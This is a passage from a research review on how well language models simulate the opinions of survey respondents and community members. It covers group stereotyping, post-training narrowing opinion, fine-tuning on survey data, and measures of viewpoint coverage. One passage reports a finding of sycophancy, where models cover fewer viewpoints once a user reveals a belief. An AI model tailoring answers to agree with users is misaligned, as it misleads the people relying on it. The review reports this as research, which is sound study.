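Describing the simulated person in the prompt can introduce errors. In the book survey, Meister and colleagues told five models to answer as Democrats. On average, the simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time. Real Democrats gave those answers 33% and 12% of the time. The models had apparently applied a stereotype that Democrats are keen readers. The gap was much smaller when the prompt also included the group's real answers to five similar questions, but the official may not have such survey data.

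Letting a model invent the simulated people makes the problem worse. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Ang Li and colleagues simulated American presidential elections and found that the results moved further left as a model invented more of each voter's description. A model asked to write rounded characters for the forum might likewise make most of the townspeople thoughtful and concerned about public transport.

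In *SimBench*, all five models tested scored lower when the prompt named a group instead of the general population, by between 1 and 5 points on average. Naming a person's gender lowered the score by about 1 point, political leanings by 5 and religious practice by 10. The models seem to be less accurate for groups defined by belief than for groups defined by age or sex. The drops in score are probably upper limits, because the researchers picked questions on which the groups differed most. They matter for the plan to simulate villagers and townspeople separately, which works only if the model gets each group's answers right.

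*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Asia. The study compared models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Pew surveys from 12 countries and territories, in English and in local languages. The models matched public opinion fairly well on broad social questions but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of religious minorities. Describing the respondent or asking in a local language only partly reduced the errors. The study used answer probabilities, so some of the mismatch may come from models' usual tendency to put too much probability on a few answers, but that wouldn't explain why they did worse on religion than on other subjects.

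A simulator can get a minority group's usual answer wrong, or it can leave out a minority opinion within a large group. These are separate errors because members of a minority group don't always hold minority opinions. Nearly all members of a small religious community, for example, may agree with most of the country about parking. Scores by group mostly detect the first error.

### Polls in the training text

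All these comparisons use surveys that predate the tests, so a model may have read the results. *SimBench* gives several reasons to think this has little effect. Most of its data come from specialised statistical files that a web scraper can't read as text. A model would also have to combine thousands of individual records to work out the answers of a group such as women in Slovakia. And if models had memorised the surveys, they should score close to 100.

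These arguments are weaker for well-known polls. Pew publishes its percentages in ordinary prose and newspapers repeat them, so a model could learn the result without ever seeing the data file. The lack of near-perfect scores rules out complete memorisation, but a model that has partly memorised a poll could still do better on it than on a new question. Among the opinion surveys, the leading models generally score best on OpinionQA, which *SimBench* names as the dataset most likely to appear in training text. That could equally reflect how much Americans write about their opinions online. The official's question about a local charge is new, so there is no published poll for a model to have memorised.

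Testing a model on events after its training text ends removes most of the doubt about whether it is repeating polls it has read. In *In Silico Sociology* (2024), Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans used a model trained on text published up to 2019 to simulate how American liberals and conservatives would answer questions about COVID-19. The simulated answers reproduced the observed differences between the two sides in 84% of cases. The model can't have read any polls about the pandemic, so it must have worked from older patterns in how liberals and conservatives write about freedom, safety and trust in institutions.

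This is good evidence that a model can apply what it has learned about a group to a new question. It is much weaker evidence about the spread of opinion, because a simulator can get the direction of a difference between two groups right while getting both groups badly wrong. If 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives supported a rule on masks, a simulation in which 99% of liberals and 1% of conservatives supported it would still correctly show more support among liberals, but it would leave out nearly all the liberals who opposed the rule and nearly all the conservatives who supported it.

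## Training experiments: what post-training removes and what training on human answers restores

Post-trained models exaggerate the differences between groups, though usually less than in that example. When Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled replies from matched models, the post-trained versions roughly doubled the differences between groups of Americans, while the base versions shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The base versions came closer to the human answers overall. Researchers disagree about why post-training has this effect, and several teams have tried to reverse it by training models on human answers.

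### The same model before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models, Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B, with their post-trained versions. They took 59 four-option questions from a Pew survey on economic inequality and ran each one for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with upper incomes. They sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

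These are the average total variation distances from the human answers. An even split had a distance of 0.271.

| Model | Sampled replies, base | Sampled replies, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

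When sampled, each base model beat its post-trained version for every group. The post-trained versions were generally better at stating percentages, except for the small Olmo model. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated percentages, did best of all at 0.142.

The higher temperature didn't restore the missing variety. Two replies from a post-trained model to the same question had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in their pairs of adjacent words as two replies from its base version.

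Suppose 60% of villagers and 30% of townspeople oppose a parking charge, a difference of 30 points. If the averages held for this question, a base model would show a difference of about 21 points and a post-trained model about 60. The base models were also better at showing which groups resemble each other. Their distances between groups correlated with the distances between human groups at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 after post-training.

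The 70% figure may make the base models look better than they are. Only about 80 to 90 of every 100 base-model replies were clear enough to sort into an answer. Two batches of 80 replies drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.1 by chance, so some of the remaining difference between groups is probably noise.

### A better simulator that is still poor

On average, the base models' sampled replies were hardly closer to the human answers than an even split. They were closer than the even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance. So the models usually got the share of each answer wrong but put most of the probability near the right part of the scale. Chance explains only a little of the error, since 80 replies drawn from the true human distribution would be about 0.07 away from it.

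Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether their largest models behave the same way, because the companies don't release the base versions. The survey also dates from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, and opinion may have changed in between. Economic inequality is a strongly partisan subject, so base models might be worse at telling groups apart on a less partisan question, such as parking.

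Even so, the difference between sampling and stating percentages explains why some benchmarks rank post-trained models higher. *SimBench*, which found that post-training helps on questions of consensus and hurts on divided ones, used answer probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones. Scored that way on the Pew questions, the large Olmo model would seem to improve with post-training, with its error falling from 0.274 to 0.185. But a hundred replies sampled from the post-trained version would give an error of 0.427. Santurkar and colleagues used answer probabilities for every model and found that training on human feedback made the match with human opinion worse.

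### An assistant playing other people

If post-trained models simulate people through the Assistant character, as Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest, their portrayals of Democrats or Protestants might well rely on stereotypes, which would exaggerate the differences between groups. Simulating people through the Assistant would also explain the better percentages, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions using whatever the model has learned.

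The simpler explanation, a general loss of entropy like the one the 1/β formula predicts, could also account for the doubled group differences. If one group splits 60/40 on a question and another splits 40/60, squaring the odds gives 69/31 and 31/69, and the difference grows from 20 points to 38. But if both groups lean the same way, at 90/10 and 80/20, squaring the odds gives about 99/1 and 94/6, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 5. Analyzing the two types of question separately would therefore be a useful test, because a general loss of entropy couldn't be the cause if post-trained models also exaggerated differences where groups lean the same way.

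The existing evidence is mixed. Meister and colleagues halved the error in GPT-4's answer probabilities by rescaling them with a temperature, as the simpler explanation predicts, but the same correction barely helped Llama 3. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation that argues for base models as simulators, Kang (2026) cites work that traces the loss of variety to an "assistant axis" in models' internal activations. The axis persists even when the prompt describes another person, which fits the Assistant explanation. Grief-Albert and colleagues say that deciding between the explanations would require finding when in post-training the variety disappears and checking whether replies for different groups pass through shared internal representations.

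The wording of the prompts may also matter. For each group, the researchers told the post-trained model to generate "the response" that a member of that group would give, which could easily be read as a request for the most likely one. For Americans in general, they asked for responses that "reflect the full range of American opinion". With that wording, the small Olmo model's error was 0.290, compared with an average of 0.386 for the six groups. The two larger models gained little or nothing, perhaps because they generate each reply without access to the others.

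### Why best guesses narrow

Making a best guess about each person's answers narrows the range of opinion even when no language model is involved. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. The researchers gave language models each person's basic details and answers to 28 questions, along with the share of the whole population that gave each answer, and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 respondents at a time. They also tried a simple regression that used only the basic details.

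| Predictor | Answers exactly right | Spread relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on basic details | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real answers. The random forest had no post-training and no Assistant character, yet its answers varied less than those of two of the three language models.

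A test that scores individual predictions favors a predictor that narrows the range of opinion. Suppose 70% of members with the same age, job and earlier answers want the village buses. The best guess for each of them is yes, which is right 70% of the time but leaves the 30% who don't want the buses out of the results. A predictor that predicted yes at random 70% of the time would reproduce the group's split, but it would be right for only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the individuals.

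For answers on a numerical scale, the total variance is the variance between the averages of different types of people plus the average variance among people of the same type. A predictor that gives everyone the average for their type keeps only the variance between types. If the facts known about each person explain half of the total variance, the predictions have √0.5, or 71%, of the real standard deviation. Knowing more about each person reduces how much spread is lost, which is probably why the random forest's predictions had a much wider spread than the regression's. Choosing each type's most likely answer usually narrows the spread too, though it can widen it if different types favour opposite ends of the scale.

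Ku and colleagues conclude that language models preserve diversity better than the random forest, but wrong answers can also add spread. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, two of the models gave answers that were more spread out than the real ones, but the three models were right only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest. The prompt also included the population's answer shares, which may have helped the models.

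The researchers then removed the part of each model's activations associated with refusing requests. If safety training were the general cause of narrowing, the answers should have become more varied. The relative spread rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. This is good evidence that learning to refuse requests is not the general cause. It is much weaker evidence about post-training as a whole, since the edited models still had all their other training in following instructions and pleasing raters. The edit may also have damaged the models, as gpt-oss's accuracy fell by 6 points.

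A simulator may narrow the range of opinion because of its training or because it was asked for a best guess. Matched pairs of base and post-trained models are still better evidence about the effect of training, although even there the researchers had to prompt the two models in each pair differently.

### Training on survey answers

One way to widen a model's range of answers is to train it on how different groups of people answer survey questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, argue that surveys suit this purpose because they explicitly link groups to opinions, which ordinary text rarely does. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions for particular groups, making it 6.5 times as large as earlier datasets. Training on it cut the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and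 people's by 32% to 46% compared with the best earlier methods.

That is a large gain over other simulators, but it leaves out an obvious competitor. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that anyone who has survey answers to train on could simply report those answers. They took five large surveys from Europe, China and around the world, drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents from each as training data, and treated the full survey as the truth. They then compared the raw sample with several kinds of simulator on 20 questions per survey. These are the average Wasserstein distances:

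| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without survey training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Raw sample, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Training on the sample's distributions, as with SubPOP | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

The untrained models were at least six times as far from the truth as the sample was. Training on the sample's distributions removed nearly all of that error, but the trained models were little more accurate than the sample itself, and Llama 3 was slightly less accurate.

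Distribution Shift Alignment, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, adds a second stage of training to deal with small groups. If the sample includes very few elderly villagers, for example, the method looks at many pairs of groups that differ only in living in a town or a village, and estimates how answers shift from one to the other. It applies that shift to the model's answers for elderly townspeople, then trains the model to give the resulting distribution for elderly villagers. The method matched the accuracy of other approaches with 53% to 69% less survey data, but the benefit almost disappeared when the sample was large.

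The theory behind the method assumes that living in a village changes opinions in the same way at every age. If elderly villagers hold a view that neither other villagers nor other elderly people share, the second stage might remove it. This seems uncommon in practice. The method came closer to the full survey than the raw sample did for 94% to 99% of groups. Training on the distributions alone did so for 48% to 63%.

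The loss that Huang and colleagues use does less to preserve rare answers within a group. It averages over the model's own answers, so dropping an answer given by 5% of a group adds only about 0.05 nats to the loss, whereas ordinary log-loss would become infinite.

The town official has a new question and may have no survey, so performance on unseen questions matters more. Huang and colleagues trained models on part of the World Values Survey from 46 countries and territories, then tested them without further training. Compared with the untrained model, the trained Qwen3-32B reduced the distance from human answers by 42% on new questions, 41% in eight African countries left out of the training data, and 32% when both the questions and the countries were new. The second stage improved on ordinary distribution training by 18% for new questions but only 7% for new countries and 5% for both,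 probably because differences between groups don't carry over well from one country to another.

### Training on experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on individual answers instead. They collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments, in which researchers showed different groups different texts and then asked every group the same questions. They fine-tuned two small post-trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

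| Model | Individual accuracy | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning before answering | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to imitate answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to tell people apart | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Even split | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Without extra training, Qwen was no better than an even split at matching the distribution of human answers. Training it to imitate human answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the even split and 0.125, the distance the researchers got by resampling the human data. But having the model reason before answering achieved much of that gain without any extra training.

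Imitation made Qwen better at matching the distribution of human answers but worse at predicting individuals, as expected, because the guesses that score best on individuals need not match the distribution. In the researchers' example, five of ten men of the same age answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Always guessing 1 scores 60% on their accuracy measure, while drawing answers in the true proportions scores 54%. When the researchers instead trained Qwen to prefer a person's real answer over someone else's, it became the most accurate model, but its distance from the human distribution fell by less than half as much as it had with imitation.

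Imitation training also restored the spread of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, human answers had a standard deviation of 0.192, GPT-4o's had 0.154, and those of a Llama 3 model trained this way had 0.195. The similar standard deviation doesn't show that rare answers came back. The researchers sampled the trained models at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cut-off of 0.9, and these settings remove answers to which the model assigns a low probability for a given person.

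When Llama 3 was trained on three-quarters of the conditions in the experiments, its distance on the remaining conditions fell from 0.219 to 0.063, lower than the 0.090 from resampling the human answers. But this test lacks the comparison that Huang and colleagues insist on. If most of the texts barely changed people's answers, copying the answers from the other conditions might have done just as well. When the model had seen the experiment but not the question, the distance fell only to 0.114.

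Gains also varied between groups. For Llama 3, the distance fell by 29% to 32% for every age group but by only 9% to 24% for party groups, another sign that political groups are harder to simulate. All the participants were American, and all the questions had fixed answers.

### Training on written replies

Even with better answers to fixed questions, the official still has no arguments to read. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained the post-trained model Qwen3-8B to write what a particular person would write. Their data contain 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, replies to political blogs and advice on Reddit. For most of the data, the model gets a profile summarising the person's earlier responses. It first describes the person's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating, then writes the reply. During training,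 a judge model rewards it for matching the person's real response on these points.

A different judge scored replies to posts that the model hadn't seen, based on how well their main points matched those of the real reply. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with about 10 for the original model. It beat the best alternative on each of the six datasets, by 4% to 36%, with an average of 16%. Models trained only to imitate the responses did worst. They copied people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side.

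This result does not show that imitation fails to preserve the range of opinion, because the test compares one generated reply with one real reply and so favours best guesses. If a member would support the charge on seven days out of ten, a perfect imitator would differ from the real reply more often than a model that always supports the charge. Rewarding matches may therefore narrow the range further. Kang cites a study in which training simulators on a judge's rewards made them assign lower probability to real human responses. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

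In another HumanLM test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it. HumanLM's version was the closest for 41% of them, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two models. The paper gives two figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share who found HumanLM's version mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. The test measured how well the models predicted each person's reply, and either figure would be impressive for that. It didn't check whether the simulated replies together covered the range of what the 111 people wrote, and none of the three models was trained only to imitate people.

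### Giving base models a life story

Kang takes the opposite approach and avoids using post-trained models to generate replies. On this view, much of the reported failure of language models to simulate people comes from asking an assistant to play a role.

The dissertation compares seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. One test compares how unpredictable a model's own text is with how badly it predicts human text, both in nats per token. For a perfect predictor, the two would be equal. These are the results on Reddit:

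| Model | Entropy of its own text | Log-loss on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 1.19 | 4.45 |

The base models' text was somewhat less predictable than human text, while the post-trained Qwen model's text was highly predictable. The post-trained model also assigned human-written text about a sixth of the probability per token that its base version did. This is strong evidence that post-training moved the model away from human writing, but weaker evidence about opinions, because most of the log-loss comes from wording, and a base model can predict wording well while getting the share of a rare view wrong.

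A base model's prompt also has to specify whom to simulate. Kang has the base model answer an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" many times to produce a large set of first-person life stories. Each story gets an estimated age, sex, education and so on, and a matching program pairs it with a real survey participant who has similar traits. The researcher then puts the story before the survey question and lets the model continue. On three Pew surveys, this method matched the human distributions more closely than earlier ways of describing simulated people, including for under-represented groups.

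Matching makes the simulated population resemble the real one in age or education, but not necessarily in opinion. Like naming a group in the prompt, it would do little to represent people who keep quiet because their view is unpopular, since a story could match a person's age and address and still give the wrong opinion. Invented details can also add a slant, as Ang Li and colleagues found when such details moved simulated elections to the left.

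Base models sometimes produce incoherent replies, so Kang also proposes having a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model pick one without rewriting it. This keeps the base model's wording, but whether it keeps the range of opinion depends on how the post-trained model chooses. If 5% of candidates strongly oppose the parking charge and the post-trained model picks such a reply only when it has no alternative, it will pick one from a set of three about once in 8,000 times, because all three must be strongly opposed. A post-trained model that rejected only incoherent replies would preserve each opinion's share, provided that opponents' replies were as coherent as everyone else's.

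## Comparisons of free text: which human viewpoints never appear in generated answers

A model that matches a poll's results exactly may still have every simulated opponent of a parking charge give the same reason. Surveys with fixed options can't detect this, because they record only which option people chose.

Book reviewers give a rating and explain their reasons, so generated reviews can be compared with human ones on both. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) made this comparison using human reviews from Goodreads, where readers rate books from one to five stars. When GPT-4.1 mini played a different invented person for each review, its average rating was 3.48, close to the human average of 3.52, but its reviews touched on only about two-thirds of the topics that people raised.

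### Turning text into countable viewpoints

To count viewpoints, researchers first split each human text into single points, which may be sentences, as in the book study, or short claims extracted by a language model. A program turns each point into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then groups points with similar embeddings, and each group stands for one viewpoint. Finally, the researchers assign the points in the model's text to the same groups and count how many fall into each.

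Embeddings often capture the subject of a sentence better than its stance. In the book study, one group combined sentences about must-read lists from people who urged others to read the book and from someone who wondered why it was on the lists. Majer and colleagues tested their groups by showing GPT-4.1 four sentences from one group and one from another, and asking it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 94.6% of the time with each group's most typical sentences and an intruder from a random group. With randomly drawn sentences and an intruder from the nearest group, it succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The harder test is closer to the task of sorting ordinary text.

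The model that does the extracting or matching, usually called the judge, makes errors too. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) used a small GPT-5 model to pick out the climate solutions mentioned in generated answers. The model found 94% of the keywords that human annotators had marked in 195 answers, and the later sorting of keywords into topics was 89% accurate. A reply that mentions an objection only to dismiss it is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the reply counts as expressing that view. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests how well models count opinions, match them and identify which side they take, which are skills a judge needs.

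Even rare false matches matter when the question is whether a view ever appears. Suppose no reply mentions deliveries, but the judge wrongly finds the delivery argument in 1% of replies. Over a hundred replies, it has a 63% chance of reporting the argument at least once. The same error would add only about one percentage point to the estimated share of replies that make the argument.

### Covering a view once and giving it its share

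*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes Overton pluralism from distributional pluralism. A model has Overton pluralism if its output includes the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers occur in the same proportions as in a target population, which is the property it needs to simulate that population faithfully.

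Suppose opponents of the parking charge give nine different reasons. The four most common account for 50%, 25%, 12% and 8% of answers, and the other five for 1% each. The table compares a hundred replies from each of two simulators with those of a fresh sample of a hundred opponents.

| Source of 100 replies | Reasons covered | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A: 92 replies with the most common reason, 1 with each of the others | 9 of 9 | 0.42 |
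| Simulator B: 53, 26, 13 and 8 replies with the four most common reasons | 4 of 9 | 0.05 |
| Another hundred opponents, on average | 7.2 of 9 | 0.08 |

Simulator A's replies include all nine reasons, so it gets a perfect score on a test of coverage, but an official who read them would think nearly all opponents had the same objection. Simulator B's replies match the true proportions more closely than those of another hundred opponents would on average, but they omit five of the nine reasons entirely.

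The last row is the fair baseline for both tests. A hundred real people would usually miss one or two of the rare reasons, so a simulator that covered seven of the nine would do about as well. A coverage score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of an equal number of held-out humans, whose texts were not used to build the groups.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

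Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had people define the viewpoints instead of relying on embeddings. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote a short statement of their view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well an answer from each of eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a model as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

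The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. Satisfying exactly one group per question would have scored 17%, so a typical answer satisfied about two groups out of six. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raised the average to 48%. On this weighted measure, satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The researchers suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because people who share a view can still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

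These scores measure something slightly different from what the official needs from a simulator. Each model wrote one answer as an assistant, and a good assistant might describe several views. A single simulated forum member should usually express one view, so a perfect simulation of one person might score only 17%. Together, the eight models' answers covered 69% of the viewpoints. Pooling answers this way is closer to what the official does with a hundred replies, though the pooled answers came from eight different systems.

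The study has no held-out human baseline because participants never rated an overview written by a person, so it isn't clear that 100% is achievable. The rare viewpoints also depend on very few people. About 60 participants answered each question, and one of the six viewpoints on gun control was supported by about 5% of them, or roughly three people.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried to replace the human ratings with predictions from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven answers. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores from human and predicted ratings, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which left most of the ranking in place. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation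 of only about 0.26 with the human ranking and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. The predicted ratings are therefore weak evidence about which model covers more views.

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) took their viewpoints from about 1,200 existing Reddit threads. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments in a thread into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. An official who mentioned in the prompt that the council favours the charge might therefore get fewer kinds of objection.

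A peer reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper objected that most of it measures whether a view is present, not how common it is, so a claim from a few comments counts about as much as a very popular one. PluralEval could therefore give Simulator A a perfect score. Covering every claim in a thread is also a demanding standard, because no single commenter would do it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reviews PluralEval, the American study and the book study, but mentions an equal-sized human comparison only for the book study.

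### Models against an equal number of people

For each of 100 books, Majer and colleagues used 1,000 human reviews to build the groups and held back 500 more to compare with generated ones. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small version of Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and two OLMo 2 models. Coverage of individual topics was lowest, at 41%, for GPT-4.1 mini with a plain request and highest, at 98%, for Gemini with invented reviewers. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased coverage for every model.

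High topic coverage isn't always a good sign. The one-billion-parameter OLMo model covered more topics than GPT-4.1 mini did with any prompt. This more likely reflects a weak model's tendency to drift off topic than a better understanding of readers, since one stray sentence is enough to count a topic as covered.

The researchers then sorted the reviews of each book into five types, based on which topics each review combined. The held-out human reviews covered 98% of the types, but the models covered only 29% to 52%. Gemini with invented reviewers had mentioned nearly every topic, but it covered only 34% of the types because it kept combining topics in similar ways. On the forum, a simulator with this problem would mention fines, deliveries and buses somewhere in its hundred replies but never produce a member who cared only about buses.

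Human reviews were unevenly spread over the five types. Their normalised entropy was about 0.50, roughly what a split of 78%, 11%, 5%, 3% and 3% would give, so models probably missed the less common types. Some of the gap may come from review length. The sorting program used the number of sentences on each topic, so it may have put short and long reviews into different types. A model that always writes reviews of similar length would then miss some types, whatever opinions those reviews contained.

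The models' training data probably included many varied reviews. DCLM, the filtered web corpus that supplied part of the OLMo models' training text, contains an estimated 150,000 Goodreads reviews. That number doesn't show whether the filter kept harsh or badly written reviews in their original proportion.

Yang and colleagues measured coverage without using fixed groups. They counted a human response as covered if at least one generated response lay within a set distance of it in the embedding space, then repeated the test with an equal number of held-out human responses in place of the generated ones. They evaluated five open post-trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten words as different from each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

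| Share of human responses covered | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Average model, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Average model, temperature 1 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Best single result | 62% | 67% | 55% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. Pooling several models helped, but the gains shrank as more models were added, and even the pool covered fewer viewpoints than one human sample of the original size. A town official who consulted five simulators would therefore probably still miss many of the viewpoints that one simulator misses.

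The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses. Held-out people also covered fewer responses at the edge of the human range than in the middle, but the models' coverage dropped more steeply. The models' responses were also in some ways more typical than people's. At a temperature of 0.3, about 97% of the uses for a rope that the models generated were close to some human response, compared with 90% of those from held-out people.

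This is good evidence that post-trained models leave out the most unusual kinds of creative work people produce, but indirect evidence about opinions. The fan fiction comparison is also somewhat inexact, because the models wrote complete short stories on request, while the human texts were short pieces people had posted to a fan site for other readers.

The distance test is also fairly loose. Two human annotators and two model judges examined 600 pairs of nearby texts. Among the pairs that the test counted as a match between model and human, they found a clearly similar use in 77% of those about uses for a rope, but clearly similar events in only 32% of those from fan fiction. Even the nearest pairs of human stories had clearly similar events in only 42% of cases. Under this test, a reply about shops losing trade might count as covering the shopkeeper's comment even if it didn't mention deliveries.

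### What fades during post-training

*Narrowing the Horizon* compares post-trained models with base models, not with people. Peter and colleagues asked 29 models, including base and post-trained versions from eight families, for the best solution to climate change. Each model received the question in 64 wordings, 50 times per wording, and the 92,800 answers covered 48 topics. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much post-training changed the chance that an answer mentioned each topic, allowing for differences between families and wordings.

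The comparison aims to identify which subjects become more or less common, which a single diversity score can't show. The study tested one specialised model, ClimateGPT, trained to answer questions about climate, and concludes that specialised models can help preserve a wider range of solutions.

The researchers justify using base models by arguing that both versions receive identical prompts. They also call the baseline conservative because base models have already lost some of the variety in human writing. The second argument is weaker, because Kang's measurements on Reddit showed that base models' text can be less predictable than human text. A base model might therefore also mention solutions that hardly anyone would propose. Extracting keywords removes irrelevant text, but it doesn't show whether people would suggest a relevant solution as often as the base model does.

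The prompts also ask for the best or most promising solution, so an assistant that always gives the answer it considers best is following instructions. A simulator asked the same question should give as many different answers as the population would.

### Speaking about a group and speaking from within it

All these comparisons treat people as one population, but the official may want to know what villagers or blind residents think. Post-trained models roughly double the differences between groups on survey questions. In free text, a simulator can also misrepresent a group's voice.

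*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) argues that training text rarely records who wrote it, so when a prompt names a group, the model draws on what outsiders write about the group as well as what members write themselves. A model asked for a blind resident's opinion of the parking charge might write mostly about blindness, while an actual blind resident might write about the cost.

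Studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities and four models, tested whether the models' answers more closely resembled those of a group's members or those of outsiders imitating a member. For some identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations. The comparison is useful because an imitation can seem plausible to outsiders but not to the people it is supposed to represent.

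They also found flattening, meaning that the simulated members of a group differed less from one another than the real members did. A simulator could avoid the first problem and still have this one, for example by repeating one convincing villager. Changing the prompts and sampling settings reduced both problems but didn't remove them. A model that imitated its training text exactly wouldn't flatten a group whose members had written enough text identifiable as theirs, so the causes probably include a shortage of such text as well as post-training.

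A simulator can match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A simulator that swaps the two groups' answers matches the combined population exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. The four studies of viewpoint coverage that met their survey's criteria all treated the people they studied as a single population, without comparing coverage between countries or between groups within a population.

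### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include many perspectives in one answer. They started with a dataset of social situations, each paired with perspectives that a machine wrote and people later reviewed. The reward for an answer depends mainly on the share of these reference perspectives it covers. It also increases if the answer's perspectives differ from each other, and slightly if the answer keeps to a fixed format.

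To measure coverage, the researchers trained an embedding model to recognise when two sentences express the same perspective. At first, several generated sentences often matched the same reference, partly because the references repeated words from the question and stock moral phrases. The researchers therefore hid common words from the question and allowed each reference to match only one sentence. Without that rule, an answer with several perspectives could have received credit for only one.

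Another model checked which reference perspectives followed from each answer. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.6 when not explicitly asked for many perspectives, 27.2 when asked, and 46.7 after training. The trained model also beat GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, by 37% in relative terms. These large gains suggest that part of the coverage problem comes from what developers reward.

The training doesn't make the model a faithful simulator, because the reward doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. In the example of the nine reasons, the model would get the same reward for mentioning one that 1% of opponents give as for the one that half of them give. The reward for distinct perspectives also discourages repetition within an answer, although many real opponents repeat each other. Such a model could give the official a useful list of objections to look for, but not the share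 of opponents who raise each one.

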